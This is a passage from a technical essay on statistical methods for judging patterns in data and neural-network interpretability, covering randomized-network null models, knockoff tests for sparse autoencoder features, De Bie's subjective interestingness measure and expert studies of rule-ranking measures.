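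Hold-out evaluation suits interpretability well because the selection can be entirely subjective. A researcher could choose 50 features by taste, write labels for them after reading one half of a text, and then test the labels on the other half. A label fitted to two firings on "axolotl" in the first half would get no credit for them. Hold-out evaluation uses up data, however, and Hämäläinen and Webb note that the outcome can depend on how the data are divided. A rare feature may fire in only one half.

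The second method, Webb's layered critical values, corrects for the whole search space but sets looser thresholds for simple patterns than for complex ones. Suppose a shop with 1,000 other products looks for rules that predict milk from up to three of them. There are 1,000 rules with one condition, 499,500 with two and about 166 million with three. At a significance level of 0.05, a uniform Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.0000000003 or less for every rule. Webb's method instead divides the 0.05 equally among the three levels, then equally among the rules at each level. The threshold for one-condition rules rises to 0.000017, more than 50,000 times higher, while the threshold for three-condition rules becomes about three times stricter. The method therefore suits searches where simple patterns are more likely to be real or useful.

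Both methods protect against patterns that would not appear in new data, but a pattern in a network's activations can recur reliably in new text and still be unrelated to what the network learned.

### Randomized networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran a standard analysis, deliberately without correcting for multiple comparisons, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It uses the term "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation.

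Its demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The analysis averaged the network's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, correlated at p < 0.05 with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

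The correlations are weak, and a correction for multiple tests would probably remove them. The paper calls this the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomized network. The probe can succeed on a random network because the network still gives different words different activations, and words such as "terrible" are good evidence about a review.

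The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample or random seed, or ignores multiple tests | Standard statistical practice |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly | Reporting the remaining error |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Richer interventions, or a narrower class of explanations |
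| Mismatch with the claim | The measured quantity is not what the claim is about | Null models, for many cases |

The BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch, since a probe can read sentiment from a layer that does nothing to compute it. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem. In its minimal example, two internal units A and B each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off either unit leaves the output unchanged, so A alone and B alone seem to explain the behavior equally well. More data of the same kind would never distinguish these explanations. Forcing A on while the input is off does, because the output then turns on, which would not happen if only B mattered.

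For mismatches, the paper proposes a test that works like swap randomization. It re-randomizes the network's weights B times, runs the whole analysis on each random network, and counts how often the result is at least as strong as the real one. With 100 random networks per task, it gave three different outcomes:

- Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, with large effects, but at no layer did they significantly beat the randomized networks. The gap did tend to grow in later layers.
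- Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the randomized networks only in the middle layers.
- Probes for the locations of places, on a small language model called Pythia-160M, clearly beat the randomized networks in the final layers. These networks kept their trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, which already predicted location fairly well (R² of about 0.45).

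So the test can reject some claims without rejecting all of them, but it is too coarse to apply to individual features. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and the features of an SAE trained on a random network do not correspond one-to-one to those of an SAE trained on the original network.

### Trained and random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared whole dictionaries. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

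- the ordinary trained model
- a version with all weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which each occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector in place of its embedding

They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature. Using only the label, it then tried to distinguish passages with the feature's active tokens marked from passages with other tokens marked. The resulting auto-interpretability score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

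For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers. The control stayed near chance, which shows that the score does measure something. In the smallest models, the randomized versions did worse than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A random network with consistent embeddings still produces similar activations whenever the same word appears, and an SAE can find those words. One feature from an untrained model fires on the word "trainers", whether the passage is about shoes, coaches or medical simulators. The feature is easy to describe, and the label "trainers" is accurate.

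The trained models differed from the randomized ones in the variety of tokens that activated each feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens, which is zero if the feature fires on only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models, while in the randomized models it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. Some features of the trained models had both high entropy and a high score, meaning that they fired on many different words for a reason that a label could describe.

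Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found learned computations. They add that their result does not show that SAEs find none. Some other measures separate trained networks from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, repeated the comparison on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The trained model was only slightly ahead on auto-interpretability but clearly ahead on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to identify a concept. Even for probing, chance is the wrong baseline, because ordinary probes reached 84% accuracy on the random model and 94% on the trained one. The random model scored higher on another measure, which tests whether removing features affects only the intended concept.

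When a score does separate trained networks from random ones, a random network can provide a rough false discovery rate. If 3,000 features of a trained network score above some threshold, and 600 features in an equally large dictionary for a random network do too, then about 20% of the 3,000 may have high scores for reasons other than training. If the scores overlapped as much as they do in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the estimate would be close to 100%, and the score would be useless for picking out learned features.

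### The knockoff study

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate for individual features with a method called knockoffs. For every feature, the method generates a fake copy, the knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they contain no information about the label beyond what the originals already provide. A regression then predicts the label from all the originals and copies together. Each feature's statistic is

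W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature contributes nothing, it and its copy are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t. The method accepts all features with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

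where q is the target false discovery rate.

The study used a dictionary of 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. It kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and set q to 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower. If the actual false discovery rate equals the 10% target, about 13 of the 129 features are false discoveries.

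Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information relevant to the task and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". The second conclusion does not follow, because the method limits false acceptances but not the number of real features it misses.

The study seems to have missed some useful features. Of the 512 statistics, 332 are positive and 180 are zero or negative. Useless features should have positive values about as often as negative ones, so they can account for only about 180 of the positive values. That leaves roughly 150 useful features, give or take 20, compared with about 116 true discoveries among the 129. This estimate is a minimum, because a weakly informative feature can also get a negative W by chance. It lowers the share of useless features only slightly, from 75% to at most about 70%.

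A bigger problem is that a "useless" feature may still be informative. The method counts a feature as null if it adds nothing to the prediction once all the other features are known. Two features that both respond to harsh criticism could each be null because of the other, although either alone would predict sentiment well. The study also tested only one label, sentiment, so a feature that responds to dates or to French would rightly fail the test without being noise. The 512 features are also the most active 1.6% of the dictionary, so the result gives little information about the rest.

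The 129 are also open to doubt because the guarantee depends on copies that are statistically interchangeable with the originals, and the study generated its copies from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the study's top features is active on only 5% of the sentences, whereas a Gaussian copy would almost never be exactly zero. The stated 10% is therefore approximate, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The study also describes features with strongly negative W as "actively misleading", but some negative values are expected under this method even from features that contribute nothing.

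Even a valid knockoff test would establish only that a feature is associated with the label, which is what "real" means in the study's title. Comparison with a randomized network tests whether training produced the association. A feature in a random network that fires on the word "terrible" could easily pass the knockoff test, because it does help to predict sentiment.

### Objections to the randomized network

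One objection to using a random network as the null is that it preserves much of the structure of language, so an SAE that finds a "trainers" feature in it has described the network correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts this, warning that a layer may still contain part-of-speech information even if it fails to beat the randomized networks, though training may not have added that information. A random network is therefore a fair null for claims about what a model learned, but not for claims about what its activations contain.

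The opposite objection is that an untrained network is too easy to beat. Beating it shows that training made a difference, but any kind of training might have done so. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve differential equations, therefore compares each network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on *other* equations. A result has to exceed the 95th percentile of these null networks. The paper rejects the more familiar method of shuffling a concept's values across the points where the network is evaluated, because shuffling destroys the concept's smooth variation from point to point. As a result, every concept beat its shuffled versions by more than five standard deviations.

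Another approach keeps the trained model and randomizes part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized and froze either the directions in the dictionary or the patterns that activate them, then trained only the rest. In a third version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted editing of the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

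This is strong evidence that the usual scores can't be used to validate a dictionary's directions. It is weaker evidence that the directions are arbitrary, because the baselines still learn a good deal. Even with a cosine limit of 0.8, a direction can reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a target that started at right angles to it. By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

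A different null model can overturn a conclusion. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined networks wired like a real brain, which had seemed to do better than randomly wired ones. The advantage fell to almost nothing once both kinds of network started from the same random initialization and the random wiring kept each unit's number of connections. Keeping the number of connections is the network counterpart of keeping row and column sums.

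Different nulls can also test different parts of one claim. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two to test whether a direction in a model's activations carries a particular piece of information. A random direction with the same statistics as the activations shows whether any typical direction would have the same effect. A direction fitted to shuffled labels shows whether the fitting procedure alone would produce it.

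The most cautious option is to require a finding to beat every null. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data, using a series of increasingly strict nulls. Its strictest check takes the 95th percentile of the results under each null and requires the real result to exceed the highest of these percentiles. This protects best against false findings, but it also rejects a true finding that fails against a null irrelevant to the claim.

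## Subjective measures and what a person already believes

A null model describes how the data would look if some structure were absent. A subjective measure requires a similar description of how a particular person expects the data to look, so the same pattern can score high for one person and close to zero for another. This can't happen with an objective measure such as lift or phi.

### Unexpectedness and actionability

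In *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995) gave two reasons why a pattern might interest one person and not another. It may be unexpected, meaning that it surprises the person, or actionable, meaning that the person can use it to their advantage. For example, signs of insider trading in a database of share deals matter to a financial regulator but are of little use to a homeless person in New York.

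Silberschatz and Tuzhilin's main example is a university database in which students rate every course and its instructor. Instructors usually get higher ratings than their courses. If one professor consistently gets lower ratings than the courses he teaches, the pattern is unexpected, and it is also actionable because he can work on his teaching. If a professor with a good record gets good ratings again, the result is expected but still actionable, because the head of department can nominate her for an award. If only 8% of a class answers the survey, when 60–90% normally do, the result is unexpected but not actionable, because the response rate is outside the head's control. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin conclude that unexpectedness and actionability are independent in general. They also believe that most unexpected patterns are actionable and vice versa, but give no evidence.

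An earlier system, KEFIR, scored something like actionability. It searched health insurance claims for indicators that had moved away from their norms. Experts listed the possible types of finding in advance, with an action for each and its probability of success, so KEFIR could rank findings by how much money the action would save. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin considered this too specific to one domain and left actionability for later work. De Bie (2011), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Data Mining*, also considers it often impractical to write down what a finding is worth to its user. Both papers therefore focus on unexpectedness.

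### How far a pattern shifts a belief

Silberschatz and Tuzhilin distinguish hard beliefs, which are constraints that no evidence can change, from soft ones. For example, if a report shows that more students answered the survey than had enrolled, the data must be wrong. A pattern that contradicts a hard belief is always interesting because it reveals a mistake. Similarly, a negative activation from an SAE whose function σ cannot output negative numbers would be interesting because it would mean the code has a bug.

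Soft beliefs come in degrees. The degree of a belief α is its probability given the evidence so far, and Bayes' rule updates it when a new pattern p arrives:

new degree = P(p | α) · old degree / [P(p | α) · old degree + P(p | not α) · (1 − old degree)]

The interestingness of the pattern is the relative change, summed over all the person's soft beliefs:

interestingness = Σ |new degree − old degree| / old degree

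Suppose the head of department is 85% confident that instructors get higher ratings than their courses. A new report gives an instructor 5.8 and the course 5.2. This report has a probability of 0.62 if the belief is true and 0.42 if it is false, so the belief rises to 0.893 and the report scores 0.051. If the two ratings are swapped, the two probabilities are swapped too, so the belief falls to 0.793 and the report scores 0.067. (The paper prints 0.047 and 0.076. The first differs because of rounding, and the second seems to divide by the new degree of belief instead of the old one.) Silberschatz and Tuzhilin prove that when the evidence is symmetric in this way and the person thinks the belief is more likely true than false, a contradicting pattern always scores at least as high as a confirming one.

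However, the score depends on how the person words the belief. The opposite belief, that instructors do *not* get higher ratings, starts at 0.15. The contradicting report raises it to 0.207, a 38% change, so the same report scores 0.38 instead of 0.067.

De Bie objects that methods of this kind treat each belief independently, so they count a belief twice if someone states it in two ways. They also miss what beliefs imply only in combination. For example, a person who knows that all the Croatian texts in a collection come from one internet forum, and that texts from that forum are full of emojis, will expect emojis in the Croatian texts.

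As a remedy, Jaroszewicz and Simovici proposed in 2004 that the user put all their beliefs into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which items depend on which. A pattern is then interesting if its observed frequency differs from the frequency the network predicts. De Bie objects that many users would not know how to build such a network, and that it cannot hold knowledge about a single record, such as that one document is unusually long.

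### From beliefs to a background distribution

De Bie represents all of a person's beliefs by one probability distribution over every possible data set, called the background distribution. The person only has to state some expectations, and the method fills in the rest of the distribution.

1. The person names some properties of the data, f_1, f_2 and so on, and gives an expected value d_i for each. If x stands for a whole data set, every expectation is a constraint on the distribution P:

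   Σ_x P(x) f_i(x) = d_i

2. Many distributions satisfy the constraints. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ_x P(x) log P(x), which is the most uncertain of them.

3. To find it, one adds a multiplier λ_i for each constraint and a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, then sets the derivative with respect to P(x) to zero. This gives

   log P(x) = μ − 1 + Σ_i λ_i f_i(x)

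4. Taking exponentials gives the distribution its final form, in which Z makes the probabilities sum to 1:

   P(x) = exp(Σ_i λ_i f_i(x)) / Z

5. The multipliers λ_i are those that minimize log Z − Σ_i λ_i d_i. This function is convex, so standard methods find the minimum quickly.

For example, suppose an analyst has 1,000 documents and believes only that the emoji feature fires on 20 of them. A data set is then a list of 1,000 zeros and ones, and f(x) is the number of ones. Under the resulting distribution, the feature fires on each document independently with probability e^λ/(1 + e^λ) = 0.02, so λ is −3.89. The documents are independent because the analyst stated no belief about how they depend on one another.

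With a belief about every row total and every column total of a table, the entry in row i and column j is a one with probability

p_ij = exp(λ_i + λ_j) / (1 + exp(λ_i + λ_j))

Swap randomization preserves these same totals exactly, but here they hold only on average. The approach also covers data other than zeros and ones. For example, positive real numbers such as activation strengths get exponential distributions when the expected row and column totals are given. *Subjectively Interesting Subgroup Discovery on Real-valued Targets* (Lijffijt, Kang and colleagues, 2017) starts from a belief about the mean and covariance, which leads to a normal distribution.

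De Bie gives two arguments for choosing the distribution with the highest entropy. The first is that any other distribution that satisfies the constraints contains information the person did not state. The second, from game theory, is that a code for the data based on the highest-entropy distribution gives the shortest expected message in the worst case. Neither argument shows that the distribution matches what the person thinks. De Bie acknowledges that it typically won't, and calls it a surrogate.

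### Information content and description length

The information content of a pattern is the negative logarithm of its probability under the background distribution, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A pattern with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 carries ten.

The most informative thing an algorithm could tell an analyst is the entire data set, which would be no help. De Bie therefore divides by description length, the cost of stating the pattern:

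subjective interestingness = information content / description length

De Bie works this out for tiles, blocks of r rows and c columns that contain only ones, such as ten documents that all contain the same three words. The information content of a tile is the sum of −log p_ij over its entries. In a table with m rows and n columns, its description length is

(r + c) · log((1 − q)/q) + (m + n) · log(1/(1 − q))

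The analyst chooses q to favour larger or smaller tiles, and De Bie sets it to the share of ones in the table. A tile's information content grows with its area, but its description length grows only with r + c, so a large block of unexpected ones scores well.

### Two analysts and one pattern

Ana and Ben are looking at the same 1,000 documents. Both know which ten are in Croatian, and both expect the emoji feature to fire on 20 documents in all. The pattern is that the feature fires on all ten Croatian documents.

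Ana has no other beliefs, so for her the feature has a 0.02 probability of firing on each document. The pattern's information content is 10 × log₂(1/0.02) = 56.4 bits. Ben knows that the Croatian texts come from the emoji-filled forum, and he expects the feature to fire on nine of them and on 11 of the other 990 documents. These two constraints give each Croatian document a probability of 0.9, so the pattern's information content for Ben is 10 × log₂(1/0.9) = 1.5 bits. The description length is the same for both, so the pattern is 37 times as interesting to Ana. The NPMI between "Croatian" and "emoji" is 0.85 regardless of what a person believes.

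A person with a false belief would learn even more. Someone who expects Croatian texts to be formal, and gives each text a probability of only 0.001 of not being formal, gets 100 bits. The framework permits this because De Bie defines the background distribution to include a person's misconceptions.

After Ana sees the pattern, her background distribution must change. De Bie conditions it on the pattern, so data sets that contradict the pattern get probability zero and the probabilities of the others rise in proportion. Here this means that the ten Croatian entries now have probability 1. The table shows how this changes the information content of three patterns for Ana.

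| The emoji feature fires on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| all ten Croatian documents | 56.4 bits | 0 |
| the five Croatian documents about football | 28.2 bits | 0 |
| all twelve documents in South Slavic languages, including the ten | 67.7 bits | 11.3 bits |

The football pattern follows from what Ana has already heard, so its value drops to zero. The South Slavic pattern keeps only the value of its two new documents. A search that always reports the pattern with the highest current ratio will therefore avoid repetition. De Bie shows that the resulting list contains at least 63% of the information in the best possible list of the same total description length. Methods that choose patterns by how well they compress the whole data set also penalize repetition, but they don't account for anyone's beliefs.

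De Bie states that reporting one tile can only lower the scores of the others, but this depends on how Ana updates her beliefs. After conditioning, her distribution predicts 10 + 990 × 0.02 = 29.8 documents with emojis, although she originally expected 20. De Bie accepts such shifts because a pattern may correct an earlier belief. But if Ana is certain that the total is 20, the remaining ten must be among the other 990 documents, so each has a probability of about 0.01. An emoji in one of them then carries 6.6 bits instead of 5.6, which makes patterns elsewhere in the data slightly more interesting.

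### How De Bie tested the measure

De Bie tested the tile measure on three collections of abstracts from scientific papers, with documents as rows and words as columns. De Bie assumed that a reader already knew the length of each abstract and the frequency of each word. One collection had 843 abstracts from the data-mining conference KDD. It contained 2.8 million sets of words that occurred together in at least five abstracts, not counting sets to which another word could be added without losing an abstract. The measure ranked these sets, and De Bie judged that many of the top 15 matched major topics in the field. A simpler method that ranks tiles by area favoured a few common words.

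Two further checks did not rely on De Bie's own judgment. In each collection, the top 50 tiles all scored higher than the best tile in a randomized copy of the data. De Bie also planted square tiles of 5 to 20 rows in the data, and the new measure was much better at finding them than ranking by area was.

These checks show that the measure finds departures from the assumed row and column totals, but not that the totals describe anyone's beliefs or that a reader would agree with the ranking. De Bie regards the subjective inspection as the true assessment of a subjective measure, but the person who inspected the list had also designed the measure. De Bie, Kontonasios and Spyropoulou (2010) call designing empirical evaluations for such measures a key challenge.

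### Whose beliefs count for a published finding

In data mining, a subjective measure scores patterns against the beliefs of the analyst who receives them. But a published finding has many readers, so its score depends on which reader's beliefs the background distribution represents.

The author is the worst person to use as the standard, because by the time of writing they have already seen the finding and its information content for them is zero. Their earlier beliefs would be usable, but only if someone wrote them down before the search.

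If a newcomer has no beliefs about whether a feature fires on a document, the highest-entropy probability is 1/2, so each document carries one bit. The emoji pattern then carries only 10 bits, compared with 56.4 for Ana. A feature for the word "the" that fires on all 1,000 documents carries 1,000 bits for the newcomer, but only 14.5 for someone who knows English and expects it to fire on each document with probability 0.99. A ranking based on a newcomer's beliefs would therefore put common knowledge first, which may suit a textbook but not a research paper.

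The field's shared beliefs are a better standard for research, because others can inspect and dispute them once someone has stated them. But these beliefs change over time, and researchers can disagree about them. Learning that the neuron discussed earlier responds to both cat faces and car fronts gives 6.6 bits to a researcher who expects one neuron in 100 to respond to unrelated things, and one bit to a researcher who expects half of them to do so. Researchers still disagree about how many neurons have a single role, so they would score this finding differently today.

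Lijffijt and colleagues apply their method to data on 1,994 US districts. The top pattern is that violent crime is high where many mothers are unmarried when they give birth. The average crime rate is 0.53 in those districts and 0.24 overall, on the data set's own scale. The researchers call this highly informative for a user with no prior expectations, but a criminologist would probably have expected much of it.

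One solution is to publish the assumed beliefs along with the score, and to give two scores when readers' beliefs differ. The mathematics allows different starting beliefs. *Formalizing complex prior information to quantify subjective interestingness of frequent pattern sets* (2011) searches real data under several realistic types of prior information, and the initial beliefs in Lijffijt and colleagues' method don't have to match the data.

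### INSIDE-GNN

*On GNN explanability with activation rules* applies De Bie's approach to the inside of a network, using a method called INSIDE-GNN. The networks it studies classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called components, for every node, and INSIDE-GNN records which components are above zero. This gives a table of ones and zeros with a row for each node and a column for each component.

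An activation rule A → c consists of a set of components A and a class c. A graph supports the rule if the network assigns it to class c and at least one of its nodes has every component in A active. The background distribution starts from the row and column totals of the table. If |A| is the number of components in the rule, then

information content = Σ over supporting graphs of max over nodes v of [−Σ over k in A of log₂ P(k is active on v)]

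description length = 0.6 · |A| + 1

The final score is the ratio of the two for graphs in class c minus the same ratio for graphs in the other class, weighted to correct for unequal class sizes.

In the paper's example, a rule with two components has two supporting graphs. The background probabilities of the two components are 0.72 and 0.34 on a node of the first graph, and 0.99 and 0.47 on a node of the second. The information content is 0.47 + 1.56 + 0.01 + 1.09 = 3.13 bits, and the description length is 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2. No graph in the other class has a node with both components active, so the score is 3.13/2.2 = 1.42.

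The arithmetic is correct, but the definitions need correcting. As written, the maximum is taken over every node in a graph, including nodes where the rule's components are inactive. The example uses only nodes where they are active, which must be the intention. The probabilities also violate the method's constraints. Component 1 is active on 5 of the example's 21 nodes, so its probabilities should add up to 5, but they add up to 13.6. The columns seem to be ordered from the most frequent component to the least frequent instead of numerically. Fitting the distribution to the example's data gives probabilities of about 0.29, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.75, which give the rule a value of 4.1 bits.

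The constant 1 in the description length can change the ranking, although the paper also says it does not. A one-component rule with 3 bits scores 1.9, and a two-component rule with 5 bits scores 2.3. Without the constant, the one-component rule would rank higher, with a score of 5.0 against 4.2.

After reporting a rule, INSIDE-GNN sets the probabilities of the entries it covers to 1, as in Ana's case, and searches again. On six data sets, one artificial and five of real molecules, it found between 20 and 60 rules each. This took from three minutes to more than two days. The paper evaluates the rules in several ways:

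- A decision tree that saw only how many nodes in a graph supported each rule reproduced the network's decisions with an accuracy of 86–98%. Some of this is easy, since about 80% of the graphs in one data set belong to a single class. The tree reached 96% there.
- Removing the part of a graph that a rule picks out should change the network's decision. On molecules that may cause mutations, it did so in up to 83% of cases, against 40% for the best competing method. However, INSIDE-GNN chose the rule for each graph by this same criterion, and often removed more of the graph. When both methods could remove only ten edges, the figures were 60% and 40%.
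- Keeping *only* the part picked out should leave the decision unchanged. Here a competitor called GNNExplainer did better on most data sets, although it kept about half of each graph.
- Some rules for the mutation data matched fragments that chemists already knew to be toxic. Several rules matched the same fragment.

The results are decent evidence that the rules capture much of what the network uses. They provide little evidence about subjective interestingness, because nobody asked a chemist what they expected or whether any rule surprised them. The updating step lowers the score of activations that earlier rules covered, but the repeated fragments show that two rules about different activations can still mean the same thing to a chemist.

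### Pairs of features with unrelated labels

Jiang and colleagues use label similarity instead of a background distribution to stand in for a person's expectations. To filter for features that often occur together despite unrelated labels, their toolkit measures co-occurrence with NPMI and label similarity with a text-embedding model. The idea is that people expect related concepts to occur together, so "dog" and "pet" would not be worth reporting.

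To test this, they added ten texts with an unusual combination of properties to 990 ordinary ones. The combinations were Croatian text with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The method recovered pairs of features that matched each combination. As a baseline, they gave the texts to a language model and asked for up to ten correlations between meaningfully different properties, but its answers changed when they shuffled the texts.

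They then repeated the test with 10,000 texts, which the language model read in ten batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which it detected each correlation. The third kind of text counts twice because it links economics to both a tone and a political position.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts planted | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
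| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The language model was clearly unreliable, but the setup of the comparison favoured the SAE method. At the lowest rate, each batch given to the language model contained about two planted texts, while the SAE method used all 20 at once. The language model could name only ten correlations per batch, while the SAE method returned every pair above its thresholds for a person to look through. The toolkit mostly relies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

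As a check on real data, Jiang and colleagues took 5,000 internet comments and kept pairs of features with an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2. They wrote new labels for both features in each pair, had a language model judge which comments contained each concept, and recomputed the NPMI from those judgments. The recomputed NPMI was generally higher than for pairs proposed by the language-model baseline or a statistical topic model. The findings included links between offensive language and mentions of race, gender and religion.

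This check confirms that most of the correlations are real, but it does not test whether anyone finds them unexpected. The toolkit also produced a finding that was surprising and actionable. In 10,000 training examples for the language model Tulu-3, features for mathematics in the prompts correlated with features for "hope" in the answers. Many answers to mathematical questions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to repeat the phrase, even for some programming questions. A developer who didn't want this could remove the phrase from the training data.

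### Unstated beliefs and trivial surprises

The main practical objection to subjective measures is that beliefs are hard to collect. De Bie concedes that asking people to specify their whole background distribution is impractical and that the introspection may be too hard. Jiang and colleagues use a dictionary with 2.1 billion pairs of features, and a person might have an expectation about any of these pairs.

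Researchers therefore usually assume what the user believes. INSIDE-GNN assumes the user already knows how often each component is active, and De Bie's tests assume the same about how often each word occurs. That is reasonable for words, since people have a rough idea which ones are common, but few people know the firing rates of a network's components. If the assumed beliefs come from the data's own totals, a pattern gets the same score for every user, so the measure is in practice an objective one with a null model that preserves the totals. It becomes subjective only when someone adds a belief that another person might not hold, as Ben did.

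Label similarity is easy to compute, but it is only a proxy for what a person expects, as Jiang and colleagues say. In a large collection of text called the Pile, their method found that features for questions and answers occur with features for software, and that biographical features occur with features for category lists. The labels are dissimilar, but the features occur together because the Pile contains many pages from the programming forum Stack Exchange and from Wikipedia. Anyone who knew this would have expected both results. Features with similar labels can also occur together unexpectedly. The labels "written in Croatian" and "written in Slovenian" are similar, but finding both languages in the same documents might be surprising.

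An improbable pattern can still be trivial. Jiang and colleagues had to filter out some pairs with a high NPMI because they were two poorly labelled features firing on the same word. Like lift, NPMI can also be too high for rare items. Two features that each fire only once, on the same document, get the maximum score of 1. Information content has a different problem, which is that small amounts add up over many records. Even for someone who is 99% sure that the feature for "the" will fire on each document, it carries 14.5 bits over 1,000 documents, more than the 11.3 bits Ana would get from two unexpected emojis. Taking description length into account does not correct this, because "fires on every document" is a short description.

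Surprise can also come from an error in the data. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin recommend checking the data whenever a pattern contradicts a soft belief. Their example is a record of someone driving 250 miles in two hours on American freeways, where people usually drive at 50 to 80 miles per hour. A subjective measure would give this record the same score whether it came from a typing mistake or a real drive at 125 miles per hour.

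## Agreement between measures, human judges and language models

Carvalho and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that most papers proposing an objective measure never show anyone the rules it ranks. The few studies that asked experts found that the measures predicted the experts' interest well for some data sets and hardly at all for others. Language models can come close to people's average ratings, but they don't reproduce how much ratings differ from person to person. For neural network features, researchers have measured agreement on whether a label fits, but apparently not on whether a feature is interesting.

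### Eleven measures and nine rules

Carvalho and colleagues used eight data sets for which they could find an expert. Three were about students, three came from Brazilian censuses, one was about researchers' publications and one about intensive-care patients. They ranked the rules from each data set by 11 measures and averaged the 11 ranks. The expert then saw nine rules, three each from the top, middle and bottom of the averaged ranking. The expert scored a rule 1 if they already knew the relationship, 2 if the rule taught them a little, and 3 if it was new to them.

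Each measure's ranking was then correlated with the expert's scores. In the table, a positive correlation means that the ranking agreed with the scores (the paper uses the opposite sign), and "strong" means at least 0.6. An average rank of 1 would mean that a measure's ranking agreed with the expert's scores better than any other measure's did on every data set.

| Measure | Average rank | Strong correlations | Lowest correlation |
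|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 4.63 | 4 of 8 | −0.45 |
| InfoChange-ADT | 4.86 | 3 of 7 | −0.15 |
| Kappa | 4.88 | 3 of 8 | −0.12 |
| Cosine | 5.00 | 4 of 8 | −0.79 |
| Leverage | 5.25 | 3 of 8 | −0.19 |
| Lift | 5.50 | 4 of 8 | −0.28 |
| Collective strength | 5.75 | 3 of 8 | −0.35 |
| Jaccard | 6.13 | 2 of 8 | −0.41 |
| Odds ratio | 6.43 | 2 of 7 | −0.48 |
| MinGen | 6.88 | 2 of 8 | −0.36 |
| Attribute surprisingness | 9.38 | 1 of 8 | −0.63 |

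Kappa and collective strength compare how often A and C are both present or both absent with how often this would happen if A and C were independent. InfoChange-ADT scores a rule by how far it departs from a more general rule, and MinGen scores it by how often dropping one condition changes the predicted category.

In the three student data sets, eight or nine of the 11 measures correlated strongly with the expert's judgments. In each of the other five, only one did: phi for the intensive-care patients, cosine for the researchers, lift for one census and InfoChange-ADT for the other two. In total, 31 of the 88 correlations were strong. Every measure also correlated negatively with the expert's judgments on at least one data set.

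Phi's first place is weak evidence that it is the best measure, because ranks varied so much between data sets that phi was significantly better than only one other measure, attribute surprisingness. Attribute surprisingness favours rules made of weak predictors, on the assumption that people already know which attributes predict the category best. In three data sets the experts clearly preferred rules made of strong predictors, perhaps because weak predictors are more often irrelevant than surprising.

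With only nine rules, a measure unrelated to the expert's scores would still reach a correlation of 0.6 about 4% of the time. InfoChange-ADT could score only two to five of each nine rules, and two of its strong correlations are each based on two rules, for which a correlation can only be 1 or −1. Without that measure, three of the 50 correlations on the five difficult data sets are strong, and chance alone would produce about two. So there is hardly any evidence that a formula worked on those data sets.

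The student data sets provide better evidence, but their 26 strong correlations are not independent. Choosing rules by their average rank favours rules on which the measures agree, so the measures tended to succeed or fail together. Each data set also had only one expert, so it is unknown whether a second expert would have agreed with the first any better than the measures did.

### Two rounds with one doctor

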